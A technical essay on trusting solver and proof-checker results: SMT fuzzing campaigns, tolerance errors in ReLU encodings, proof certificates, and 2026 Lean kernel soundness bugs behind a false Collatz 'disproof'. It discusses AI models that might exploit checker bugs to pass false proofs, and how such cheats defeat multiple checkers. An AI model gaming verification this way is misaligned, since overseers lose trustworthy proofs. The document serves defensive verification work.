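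A second method combines two formulas that have the same known answer. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, give the example of "x > 0 and x > 1" and "y < 0 and y < 1". Both have solutions. If z stands for x + y, then x equals z − y and y equals z − x, so some occurrences of x and y can change form:

x > 0, z − y > 1, z − x < 0, y < 1

Solutions of the original formulas still work (for example, x = 2, y = −1 and z = 1), but the solver must now handle three linked variables. A similar construction combines two unsatisfiable formulas, so the method can expose both wrong "unsat" answers and wrong "sat" answers.

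The tool YinYang generated about 800 million formulas in four months of 2019. It found 45 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, the successor of CVC3, and 29 of these were wrong answers. All 45 were in the handling of strings or nonlinear arithmetic, where variables can be multiplied together. For one unsatisfiable string formula, both solvers returned "satisfiable", so comparing their answers would not have revealed the error. CVC4's developers had missed a special case for converting an empty string to a number.

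### Changing one operator at a time

The same three researchers then tried something simpler. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*, describe OpFuzz, a program of 212 lines that replaces an operator in a formula with another that accepts the same kinds of data, such as ">" with "=". It then compares the answers of Z3 and CVC4. Two such replacements produced this formula about a real number a:

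2a/a = a/a = 1

If a is not 0, the first fraction is 2 and the formula is false. But the standard input language for SMT solvers lets a division by zero have any value, as long as the same division always has the same value. When a is 0, both fractions become 0/0, which can equal 1. The formula is therefore satisfiable, but Z3 returned "unsatisfiable".

In one year OpFuzz found 819 confirmed bugs, including 184 wrong answers, 125 of which the solvers gave with their default settings. Z3 gave 157 of the wrong answers, of which 56 involved strings, 53 nonlinear arithmetic, 14 purely linear arithmetic and 10 bit-vectors. OpFuzz tested each theory in proportion to the number of example formulas available for it, so these counts are not error rates. The low count for linear arithmetic is therefore only mildly reassuring for verifying ReLU networks, which requires no other theory.

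Such testing found 1,825 bugs in Z3, CVC4 and its successor cvc5 between July 2019 and July 2024. *Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers* (Winterer, 2024) classifies 483 of them as soundness bugs, 395 in Z3 and 88 in CVC4 and cvc5. Z3's public bug tracker had collected only 146 soundness bugs between April 2015 and October 2019, 24 of them found by YinYang. Ordinary use had therefore exposed only a small part of what deliberate testing could find.

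Some of the formulas are very short. Winterer and Su (2024) generated formulas in order of size and found a critical bug in cvc5 with a single condition on an integer a:

tan(sin(sin(a))) > a

The left side always lies between about −1.12 and 1.12, so a = −2 is a solution, but cvc5 got the answer wrong.

### Campaigns that use language models

Solvers keep gaining new theories, and someone has to write a formula generator for each. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) used GPT-4 to write these generators from the solvers' documentation, and didn't need the model after that. Earlier tools had used language models to write complete formulas, about half of which were invalid.

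Once4All tested Z3 and cvc5 on about ten million formulas. Eleven of the bugs it found involved new or solver-specific theories that older fuzzers could not reach. In cvc5's theory of finite fields (arithmetic modulo a prime), for example, the code left out a multiplication when it added up constants. Most of the other bugs were crashes:

| Campaign | Bugs | Wrong "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" |
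|---|---|---|
| Mansur and colleagues, STORM | 29 (counts only false "unsatisfiable") | 29 |
| Winterer and colleagues, YinYang | 45 | 29 |
| Winterer and colleagues, OpFuzz | 819 | 184 |
| Sun and colleagues, Once4All | 45 | 4 |

Two other tools that use language models show a similar pattern. *ELFuzz* (2025) lists five bugs in cvc5: crashes, endless loops and a security fault in an error message. In *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026), Maltsis and Winterer used a language model to label the parts of example programs so that a fuzzer could swap them safely. In six months they reported 135 bugs in 27 programs, mostly compilers but also Z3 and cvc5.

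The smaller share of wrong answers may mean that solvers have improved, and Winterer found signs of better correctness in recent versions of Z3 and cvc5. The smaller share may also reflect which bugs each testing tool is good at finding. Large parts of the solvers remain untested, and in a 24-hour trial Once4All usually ran less than half of their code.

Newer SMT theories still contain serious bugs. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives an example that a person can solve at sight. A set B is a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3}, it contains 0, and the union of B with itself has four elements. The solution is B = {0, 1, 2, 3}, but every version of Z3 tested returned "unsatisfiable" with its default settings, including one with recent fixes to the same theory.

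### Tolerances in integer programming

SMT solvers usually do linear arithmetic in exact fractions, but commercial integer-programming solvers use floating-point numbers, so they have to accept solutions that violate a constraint very slightly. Gurobi, for example, by default treats a variable's value as an integer if it is within 10^−5 of an integer.

This matters for the usual encoding of a ReLU neuron. If the neuron's input is x and its output is y, the encoding adds a variable a that must be 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on:

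y ≥ 0
y ≥ x
y ≤ M·a
y ≤ x + M·(1 − a)

M is a constant at least as large as the largest absolute value x can take. When a is 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0. When a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal x.

Suppose M is 10^6 and the solver accepts a = 10^−5 as zero. The third constraint then lets y reach 10^6 · 10^−5 = 10. An inactive neuron with an input of −3 can therefore output 10 in the solver's solution, although its real output is 0. If the property is that y stays below 5, the solver reports a violation that does not exist. Running the network exposes this false alarm, but the verifier still has no proof, because there could be a real violation elsewhere. A smaller M reduces the problem. If the verifier first shows that x always lies between −20 and 20, it can set M to 20, and the largest false output is 0.0002.

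Accepting slightly wrong solutions adds solutions, so by itself it cannot hide a violation. Rounding inside the solver can. The solver splits the problem into branches, such as one with a = 0 and one with a = 1, and discards a branch when it finds that no solution can exist there. One quick test computes the largest value that an expression can reach. Suppose a branch contains these constraints, with v between 0 and 1:

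u = 10^17 + v
u − 10^17 ≥ 0.5

Any v from 0.5 to 1 gives a solution. But double-precision numbers near 10^17 are 16 apart, so the computed upper limit for u, 10^17 + 1, rounds to 10^17. The solver then computes a maximum of 0 for u − 10^17. This misses the requirement by 0.5, far more than any tolerance allows, so the solver discards the branch. If the only violations were in that branch, the verifier wrongly reports that the property is proved. Zombori and colleagues hid their backdoor by making solvers lose a 1 in a similar way.

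Large constants make such errors more likely, but the errors also occur without them. *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming* (Neumaier and Shcherbina, 2004) gives an example that many of the leading solvers of the time got wrong, even though all its coefficients and its solution are small whole numbers.

### Certificates for SAT

Testing can find bugs, but it cannot establish that a particular "unsatisfiable" is right. A proof certificate can. Take four conditions, which SAT researchers call *clauses*:

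1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

If a were false, clause 1 would force b to be true and clause 2 would force it to be false, so a must be true. The solver records "a" as a new clause. With a true, clause 3 forces b to be true and clause 4 forces it to be false, so there is no solution. A checker can confirm each recorded clause by assuming its opposite and following the forced values until they contradict each other.

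*DRAT*, the standard certificate format for SAT, lists such added clauses. It also records when the solver deletes clauses it no longer needs, which reduces the checker's work. Some solving techniques add clauses that do not follow from the existing ones. DRAT permits this if the checker can confirm that the new clause does not make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

A DRAT checker has to search for the clauses that produce each contradiction, whereas the *LRAT* format lists them. In the example, the certificate would record that "a" comes from clauses 1 and 2, and that the final contradiction comes from "a" and clauses 3 and 4. The checker only follows these references, which makes it simple enough to verify. Tan, Heule and Myreen (2021) proved one such checker, cake_lpr, correct down to its machine code. An unverified program can convert DRAT to LRAT beforehand, and the verified checker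 rejects the result if that program makes a mistake.

Checking a proof can take longer than solving the problem. The 2020 SAT Competition gave solvers 5,000 seconds per problem and the proof checker 40,000. In *Faster LRAT Checking Than Solving with CaDiCaL* (2023), Pollitt, Fleury and Biere reduced the checking time by making the solver CaDiCaL write LRAT proofs directly. Storage can also be a problem. In 2016, Heule, Kullmann and Marek produced a proof of about 200 terabytes for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, a question about colouring whole numbers.

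Arguments that involve counting are awkward to write as clauses. *VeriPB*, another format and checker, works with linear inequalities between variables that are 0 or 1. For example, it can add up

x + y ≥ 1
y + z ≥ 1
x + z ≥ 1

to get 2x + 2y + 2z ≥ 3. Dividing by 2 gives x + y + z ≥ 1.5, and since the left side is a whole number, it must be at least 2. VeriPB suits integer programs in which every variable is a whole number. A ReLU network has inputs that vary continuously, so it needs a different format.

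### Certificates for SMT

An SMT certificate must also justify the steps in each theory. For linear arithmetic, a list of multipliers is enough. At ε = 0.3, the certificate for the two-neuron classifier combines h₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂, h₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂ and x₁ ≥ 0.7 with multipliers 1, 1 and 2.

Other theories are harder because a solver simplifies formulas with many rules, and every rule needs a counterpart in the proof format and the checker. Alethe, a format that the solvers veriT and cvc5 can write, is one attempt at a common standard. *Flexible Proof Production in an Industrial-Strength SMT Solver* (Barbosa et al., 2022) reports that cvc5 can produce detailed proofs for most of its components with acceptable overhead. The remaining gaps are likely to be in newer or more complicated code, where certificates would be most useful.

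The checker can also be wrong. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* reports that its tests produced 229 cases in which existing proof checkers accepted a proof that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable. Its own checkers, which AI agents wrote and proved correct, rejected every bad certificate. An unverified checker is still useful, because a wrong answer is accepted only if both the solver and the checker fail. But a user who wants to rely on the checker instead of the solver needs a reason to trust it more.

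### Safe bounds and exact integer programming

Integer-programming solvers also use multipliers. To decide whether to discard a branch, the solver ignores the whole-number requirements and solves the remaining *linear program*. This gives a lower bound on the quantity it is minimising, and multipliers that should prove the bound but may not quite do so because of rounding.

Neumaier and Shcherbina's repair is to calculate what the imperfect multipliers do prove. Suppose the linear program minimises c·x, where x is the list of variables, subject to Ax ≥ b and a lower limit l and upper limit u for each variable. Let y be any list of multipliers that are zero or more. Every valid x makes y·(Ax − b) at least zero, so subtracting it cannot increase the result:

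c·x ≥ c·x − y·(Ax − b) = y·b + r·x, where r = c − Aᵀy

Each term rⱼxⱼ is smallest when xⱼ is at one of its limits. This gives the safe bound:

c·x ≥ y·b + Σ min(rⱼlⱼ, rⱼuⱼ)

The program evaluates the right side with outward rounding and keeps the lower end. Bad multipliers can weaken the bound but cannot make it false.

In the two-neuron example, the multipliers for the inequalities on h₁ and h₂ should both be 1, which gives the true minimum score of 0.4. Suppose the solver returns 1 and 1.001 instead. The calculation becomes

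h₁ + h₂ − 1 ≥ 2.001x₁ − 0.001x₂ − 0.001h₂ − 1

Since x₁ is at least 0.7, x₂ is at most 0.3 and h₂ is at most 1.6, the right side is at least 0.3988, so the error in the multiplier barely weakens the bound. But if the only known upper limit on h₂ were 10^6, the term 0.001h₂ could be as large as 1,000 and the bound would be about −1,000, which is correct but useless. The method therefore needs reasonably tight limits on the variables, as the ReLU encoding does.

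Cook, Koch, Steffy and Wolter (2013) built an exact version of SCIP, an integer-programming solver, that uses floating-point arithmetic to guide the search and safe bounds to discard branches. When a safe bound is too weak, the solver uses other methods, such as solving the linear program in exact fractions. They found it only moderately slower than a floating-point solver when both used plain branching, without the many additional techniques of commercial solvers. *A computational status update for exact rational mixed integer programming* (Eifler and Gleixner, 2022) describes a revised version that is on average 10.7 times as fast as the original and solved 2.9 times as many problems from a standard benchmark within two hours.

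The revised version can also write certificates in the *VIPR* format, which Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy introduced in *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2017). A VIPR certificate derives new inequalities by adding multiples of earlier ones and by rounding where integer variables allow it. It justifies a branching step by deriving the same conclusion from a ≤ 0 and from a ≥ 1, then dropping both assumptions. The checker works in exact fractions, so it needs no tolerances. Unlike VeriPB, VIPR allows continuous variables and can therefore handle the ReLU encoding.

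### Errors in the translation

All these certificates apply only to the problem the solver received. If the verifier translated the network incorrectly, a valid certificate can support a false claim about the network.

The constant M is a likely source of such errors. Suppose a neuron can output 8, but a bug in the code that computes bounds gives M = 5. The constraint y ≤ 5a then excludes every input for which the neuron outputs more than 5. If all the violations are among those inputs, the encoded problem is unsatisfiable, and even a verified checker will accept the certificate. A bug like the one in auto_LiRPA could have this effect in a verifier that used auto_LiRPA's bounds for M. A complete certificate must therefore also prove that each value of M is a valid bound.

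Weights cause a smaller problem of the same kind. If the verifier writes a weight as 0.1, an exact solver reads it as one tenth. The single-precision number in the network is about 0.1000000015, so the certificate applies to a slightly different function. Writing every weight out in full fixes this, but it doesn't account for the rounding that happens when the network runs.

A solver's input language can be ambiguous. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* examined the standard's definition of an operation that interprets a string of bits as a floating-point number. A literal reading of the definition gives different results from Z3 on 12,867 inputs. A checker that followed the text and a solver that followed common practice could therefore prove different things even if neither had a programming error.

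Researchers can close much of this gap by moving the translation into the verified checker. Gocht, McCreesh, Myreen and colleagues (2024) did this in *End-to-End Verification for Subgraph Solving* for the problem of finding one graph inside another. Their checker reads the original graphs and generates the constraints itself, so users no longer have to trust the solver's translation. A checker for neural networks could read the weights in the same way, and some neural-network verifiers already produce proofs that it could use.

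## How proof assistants have come to accept false theorems

A proof certificate shifts trust from the solver to the program that checks the certificate. The kernels of proof assistants are among the most widely trusted checkers, and tools such as the verified SAT checker cake_lpr also depend on them. Yet kernels have accepted proofs of False. Sometimes the logic was inconsistent, so even a flawless kernel would have accepted the proof (a failure of premise 2). In other cases the logic was consistent but the kernel implemented it incorrectly (a failure of premise 3).

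Lean and Rocq treat a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as an element of that type. True has an element, False has none, and a proof that A implies B is a function from A to B. To check a proof of a statement, the kernel checks that an expression has that statement's type. If the kernel makes a mistake about types, it can therefore accept a harmless expression as a proof of any statement, including a false one.

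### Logics that proved False

In 1971, Per Martin-Löf proposed a type theory in which the collection of all types was itself a type. Jean-Yves Girard showed soon afterwards that False can be proved in this theory. He adapted a paradox about orderings, because Russell's paradox does not carry over directly to such a theory, where "x is not an element of x" cannot be written.

An ordering is *well-founded* if it has no endless descending chain. The numbers 0, 1, 2, … are well-founded, but the integers are not, because they descend forever through the negative numbers. Call a well-founded ordering A smaller than another, B, if a copy of A fits inside B below some element of B. The argument then runs as follows:

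1. Let U be the collection of all well-founded orderings, arranged by size. U is well-founded too, because an endless chain of ever smaller orderings, each fitting inside the one before, would produce an endless descending chain inside the first.
2. Every well-founded ordering A is smaller than U. To fit A inside U, send each element a to the part of A below a. All these parts are smaller than A, so the copy lies below the element A of U.
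3. If the collection of all types is a type, then U is an ordering on a type, so U is one of its own elements. By step 2, U is smaller than itself, which gives the endless chain U > U > U > … and contradicts step 1.

Lean and Rocq block step 3 by sorting types into *universes*. The type of whole numbers belongs to the first universe, the first universe belongs to the second, and so on, so no universe contains itself. Statements have a universe of their own, called Prop. The kernel therefore has to keep track of universe levels, and a mistake in doing so can bring a contradiction back.

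An axiom that looks harmless can also make a logic inconsistent. Under *propositional extensionality*, two statements are equal if each implies the other. This axiom holds in the usual set-theoretic interpretation, and Lean includes it as a standard axiom. Users of Coq, since renamed Rocq, thought they could add it safely until December 2013, when Daniel Schepler and Maxime Dénès showed that it was inconsistent with Coq's termination check.

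Coq needs that check because a function that never returns could otherwise serve as a proof. The definition f(x) = f(x) fits any result type, including False. Coq therefore allows a recursive call only on a piece of the original argument. The way around this restriction starts with a type T whose elements each consist of a function from False to T. Such a function exists because False has no elements, so T has an element and is true as a statement. "False implies T" is also true, so the axiom makes it equal to T.

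A recursive function c then maps T to False. Given x, it takes out the function g inside x, uses the equality to reclassify g as an element of T, and returns c(g). The termination check accepted this because g is a piece of x. But once g counts as an element of T, nothing guarantees that it is smaller than x, so the recursion may never end. Applying c to the element of T proves False. Coq's developers tightened the check. The construction needed the axiom to prove False, but people routinely add axioms of this kind to Coq.

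Isabelle/HOL has a simpler logic, and its trouble came from definitions. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu published a proof of False that needed no extra axioms, only two definitions:

- T is a type with one element for each member of the set {true, c}.
- c is the statement that T has at least two different elements.

Isabelle once accepted two definitions that together produce a contradiction. One defined a type T from the set {true, c}, and the other defined the Boolean constant c to be true exactly when T has more than one element. If c is true, the set is {true}, so T has one element and c is false. If c is false, the set is {true, false}, so T has two elements and c is true. Isabelle already rejected constants defined in terms of each other, but it didn't follow dependencies that passed through a type. It now does, and Kunčar and Popescu proved that the definitions it still allows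 cannot produce a contradiction.

Lean's logic has strong support. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, credit Werner and Carneiro with the proof that it is *equiconsistent* with standard set theory plus infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, meaning that either both are contradictory or neither is. (A strongly inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size that the usual operations on smaller sets can never reach. Such sizes make room for Lean's universes.)

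Equiconsistency does not rule out false theorems, because a consistent theory can prove false statements about whole numbers. Bresolin and Mamino prove a stronger result, that Lean's logic and the extended set theory prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which concerns whole numbers and sets of them. The Collatz conjecture can be stated in second-order arithmetic, so if Lean's logic itself refuted it, that set theory would too.

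### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it. In his postmortem, de Moura traces the error to nested inductive types.

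A user defines an *inductive type* by listing its *constructors*, the ways to make an element. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by another list. In Lean, List A is the type of lists whose items have type A, and A is its *parameter*. A *nested* inductive type uses itself as a parameter of another type. One can define a tree as a node that holds a list of trees, so the definition of Tree uses List Tree.

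The kernel reduces nested types to a simpler case. As a source-code comment quoted in Lean's Zulip Chat Archive describes, it makes auxiliary copies of the containers. For Tree, it makes a special-purpose copy of List, which might be called TreeList:

- The empty TreeList is a TreeList.
- A Tree followed by a TreeList is a TreeList.

A Tree is now a node that holds a TreeList. Nothing is nested any more, so the kernel can check the two types together. It then changes TreeList back to List Tree.

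The copy contains only what the container's constructors mention. For example, a type Box might have two parameters, A and b, and one constructor, which stores an element of A. No constructor field mentions b, which makes it a *phantom* parameter. If a tree node holds a Box Tree b, the kernel's copy of Box stores a Tree and omits b. The kernel checks and accepts the copy, then restores the original expression, including b, without ever checking b.

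According to Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, part of a public test collection for Lean checkers, the expression used for b in the Collatz proof read the first field of a record type, C, from a value of an unrelated record type, W. Any type check would have rejected it.

*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) describes a second part of the exploit. The kernel computes a short number, called a hash, from each expression to speed up its work. The exploit contained two different expressions with the same hash, so the kernel assigned a type that didn't match what the expression meant. A value of one type could then pass for a value of another, which made it possible to prove False.

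The bug allows a proof of False, from which the negation of the Collatz conjecture follows in one step, as does any other statement. Brossard used the same bug to prove 0 = 1. Lean's command for listing the axioms behind a theorem listed none, and the kernel's strictest mode gave no warning.

Nobody would have written this proof by accident, because the *elaborator*, the part of Lean that translates source text into kernel expressions, checks b and catches the error. To bypass the elaborator, an exploit has to use a *metaprogram*, a program that runs inside Lean and can send a definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprograms. De Moura calls that misguided, because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly, and Lean's design relies on the kernel to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

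On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. De Moura's team had a fix within an hour, and Lean 4.32.2 (2026), released the same day, included it. Arthur Adjedj then pointed out a related case that the fix missed, in which the hidden parameter has a valid type but is not the one the definition should use. According to Lean's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"*, nobody is known to have derived False from it, but the kernel now rejects such definitions too.

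### Why the second checker passed it

Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, the main external checker for Lean, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. Nanoda checked b, but when an expression read a field from a record, it did not check that the record had the type the expression named, so it accepted an expression that read a C-field from a W. Jeremy Chen had reported this unrelated bug, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report, but the Collatz proof had passed an older version of nanoda.

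The same expression therefore got past both programs, because the official kernel never checked it and the old version of nanoda checked it but missed its one error. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

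De Moura concludes that independent checking still works if users keep both programs up to date, because getting a false theorem past both took two distinct bugs. That conclusion is reasonable for proofs written in good faith, but much less reasonable for a proof that a person or model has designed to exploit known weaknesses in both programs.

A third checker, lean4lean, would not have helped, because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's and had the same bug. Its developer, Mario Carneiro, is proving lean4lean correct, but the proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura expects that finishing that part of the proof would have exposed the bug.

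### Which bugs survive export

For proofs from people or programs that might cheat, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator. It checks an exported copy of the proof, away from any metaprogram that came with it. This defeats exploits that need a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel. It doesn't help if the fault is in the definition itself, because the definition is in the exported file. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) classify the kernel fixes of that summer on this basis:

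| What the kernel got wrong | Soundness bug? | Survives export? |
|---|---|---|
| It left phantom parameters unchecked | yes | yes |
| It failed to recognise some universe levels that can turn out to be Prop | yes | yes |
| It allowed stray variables in the value of an "opaque" constant | yes | no |
| It mishandled the module system, which divides code among files | yes | no |
| It let users choose names that clash with those of its auxiliary copies | yes | no |
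| It lacked other checks for stray variables | possibly | no |
| It did not compare universe levels across some recursive definitions | not known | no known exploit |
| It did not simplify universe levels fully for inductive types | no | not applicable |

Four more changes add checks without fixing a known soundness bug. Export alone stops three of the five definite soundness bugs. The other two require a different checker, and the current version of nanoda catches both.

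Malformed data can also cause soundness failures. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), posted in January, gives a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. A metaprogram passed the kernel a natural-number constant whose stored value was negative, about −4.3 billion. Lean then proved that this number was not at most 2^63 − 1 and also not greater than 2^63 − 1. The theorem followed from this contradiction.

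### Searches with AI models

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin reported the results of an AI-assisted search for proofs of False. It found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda and none in Lean's official kernel. The search missed the phantom-parameter bug, which according to Brossard was in every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0. Finding no proofs of False in one search was therefore weak evidence that Lean's kernel had no bugs.

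Patrick Hulin found the bug in the handling of opaque constants in July, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. When a mathematician writes "let x be a number", x has a meaning only in what follows. A finished definition must not contain an x that was never introduced. The kernel enforced this rule for ordinary definitions and theorems but not for opaque constants, whose values other proofs cannot look up. Lean 4.32.1 (2026) fixed the bug on July 22. The bug mattered little in practice because a metaprogram in the same process already has cruder ways to fake a proof.

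After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers examine the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. De Moura lists six resulting fixes. According to the release notes, three of them fixed soundness bugs and one fixed a possible soundness bug. Nanoda caught every mistake found in this audit.

Selsam then used OpenAI's internal models to find three more bugs that allowed a proof of False, which Lean 4.33.1 (2026) fixed on August 21. De Moura published a second postmortem on August 24. One bug was a memory fault in Lean's runtime that could corrupt the kernel on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The other two were in how the kernel checks proofs.

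**Reading data out of a proof.** Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it must not let anyone read data back out of a proof. Otherwise, one could prove the same statement twice, storing `true` in one proof and `false` in the other. Because the proofs count as equal, reading the stored values would give `true = false`, from which one could prove `False`.

As a safeguard, Lean's kernel tests whether a type is a statement before it lets an expression read a field. The flawed version of this test simplified the type's universe and checked whether the result was Prop. If the simplification got stuck partway, the kernel treated the type as a non-statement and allowed the read, when it should have rejected the expression. The exploit in Lean's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"* defines a family of types that simplify to statements in the definition, then picks a member for which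 the simplification gets stuck and reads its data.

Nanoda accepted this proof too, apparently because it had the same bug. Independent programmers can make the same mistake, so a bogus proof can pass two checkers by exploiting one bug they share, whereas the Collatz proof exploited two different bugs. Lean's developers had to fix the bug twice, because the code for inductive types contained its own copy of the faulty test.

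A variant in Lean's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"*, which OpenAI's models generated, uses induction and propositional extensionality to extract the data indirectly instead of reading a field. The actual repair rejects the stuck type itself, so it catches this variant, which a repair that only blocked the forbidden reading would have missed.

The kernel constantly tests whether two expressions are equal by definition, and the result for the same pair could change during a single check, depending on earlier comparisons. The test never confirms a false equality, but it misses some true ones. It may therefore confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. Once a, b and c were in one group, it would also confirm that a equals c, which was correct but could differ from its earlier result.

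A kernel can accept a false theorem when it does a job in several passes and the same equality check gives different results in each. For every inductive type, the kernel generates a *recursor*, the rule for induction on that type. One pass determines which inputs the recursor takes, and another determines how to compute with them. In Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, an equality holds during the first pass and fails during the second. One step of the recursor then expects four inputs, including an induction hypothesis (the assumption that the claim holds for a smaller element), but the computation supplies only three. The next input takes the place of the missing hypothesis, where it has the wrong type, and the proof uses this mismatch to derive False.

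Rechecking the exported proof with the official kernel did not expose the error, because the kernel rebuilt the same faulty recursor from the exported file. Nanoda, which constructs recursors in its own way, rejected the proof. Lean's kernel now stores the answer for each pair of expressions separately and checks every recursor it generates. The recursor check must confirm that the result has the type the recursor specifies. Checking only that the result has some type would have missed the error, because a function missing its last argument still has a valid type.

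AI-assisted searches also find faults outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) presented a short "proof" that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. Trail of Bits, a security company, had found the underlying fault in a function that cuts up strings while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

### Comparison with earlier years

Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq. Lean's developers fixed eight definite soundness bugs between July 22 and August 21, 2026, including the one in the runtime. These figures are for different programs, and neither measures how many bugs a kernel contains. Still, much of the difference must come from more intensive searching. The phantom-parameter bug had been in Lean 4 from the start and was found once AI models were good enough to look for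 it. Testing also uncovered bugs in SMT solvers, on a larger scale.

Ordinary mathematics in Lean is probably safe from these bugs. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0 (2026), the three August exploits need deliberately constructed input, and the Collatz bug could not be triggered from normal source code. The people at risk are those who accept proofs from strangers, or from AI models that have an incentive to get past the checker. De Moura said of the Collatz exploit, "This is going to keep happening," and Brossard, who quotes him, advises organisations that use Lean for security-critical work to recheck their existing proofs with a repaired kernel.

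Paulson blames the size of the kernels. Lean and Rocq build inductive types or recursive functions into the kernel, whereas Isabelle and the related systems HOL Light and HOL4 derive them from a few basic axioms. For example, to define lists, Isabelle starts with an operation that takes a set and adds the empty list and every list one item longer than a list already in the set. It then proves that there is a smallest set to which this operation adds nothing new. That set contains exactly the lists. A mistake in the code that does this cannot create a false theorem, because the code is outside the LCF-style kernel. Paulson compares deriving definitions this way to breaking rocks and understands why developers avoid it.

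The 2026 bugs partly support this diagnosis. The unchecked phantom parameters, the clashing names and the faulty recursor all came from kernel code for inductive types, which Isabelle's kernel does not contain, but the stray variables and the memory fault had other causes. Isabelle's circular definitions also show that a small logic can fail when the rules around it are too loose. Paulson ranks HOL Light and HOL4 as the safest of these systems, with Isabelle close behind. He is probably right that they contain fewer bugs, but Stérin's empty result for Lean is a reason not to trust a low count until someone has searched those kernels as thoroughly.

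## Second checkers and checkers that are themselves proved correct

Any kernel may contain an undiscovered bug. A user can guard against this by running several kernels on the same proof, or by choosing a kernel whose developers have proved that it never accepts a false theorem. Lean now supports both. Version 4.35.0 comes with `lake check`, a command that exports a finished development and rechecks it in a sandbox. As de Moura explains, the `--paranoid` option runs four more kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The last two come with machine-checked proofs about themselves.

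### Whether checkers fail independently

The case for using several checkers depends on each one rejecting most false proofs and on their errors being independent, meaning that a false proof accepted by one checker is no more likely than any other to be accepted by the next. If two such checkers each accepted one false proof in 1,000, only one in a million would get past both. The second checker would catch no false proofs that the first had missed if they always erred on the same ones.

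In 1986, when many engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the premise that such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independence would predict, and eight versions failed together on two of those inputs. Some inputs were hard to handle correctly, and people working separately got the same ones wrong.

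Lean checkers show a similar pattern. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, runs 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs. In late 2026, 27 of the checkers accepted none of the proofs, and the other nine made 29 wrong acceptances in total. If those errors were random, more than three would rarely fall on the same proof, but six checkers accepted the same one. The six are written in five programming languages, so using a different language does not by itself make a checker independent. Judging by their names, the six include two pairs of checkers that are each variants of a single project, which explains part of the overlap.

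The clean record of the 27 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tests are public and developers use them to debug their checkers. A checker can pass all 97 tests and still share an undiscovered bug with the official kernel.

Copying an algorithm can reproduce its bugs, much as copying code does. This is why lean4lean had the same Collatz bug as the official kernel, even though it is written in a different language.

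Independence also matters less when somebody is trying to cheat, because Knight and Leveson's inputs were random, whereas a cheat searches for a proof that works. Knowing one bug in each checker still isn't enough. If a proof exploits a bug in the official kernel, nanoda will normally reject it at that point, and a second exploit elsewhere in the proof doesn't help. The cheat needs a single expression that both programs get wrong, each because of its own bug, like the one the Collatz proof was built around. Two unrelated bugs often can't be exploited by the same expression, and each additional checker makes it less likely that one expression will fool them all.

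Sources disagree about how seriously to take deliberate cheating. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends the stricter checks for them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. The stricter checks require little more than computing time, so they seem the better default even if Breitner's experience is typical.

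### Paulson and de Moura on stored proofs

A second checker needs a stored proof to read. Paulson argued on July 30, 2026 that storing proofs does more harm than good. He observed that only systems that store proofs seem to need inductive types and recursive functions in the kernel. He also knew of no case where an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through.

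In his postmortem two days later, de Moura drew the opposite lesson. Storing the proof separates the program that writes it from the program that checks it, so anyone can recheck it in a clean process. He also reported that nanoda caught every programming mistake that an AI audit had just found in Lean's kernel.

Both this and Paulson's statement can be true, although they seem to conflict. The AI system found those mistakes, and nanoda turned out not to share them. Running nanoda would have protected a user, but nobody discovered a bug by seeing nanoda reject a proof. In his slides, De Moura makes the stronger claim that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. That is plausible, but no published account of Lean's 2026 kernel bugs describes a bug being found this way.

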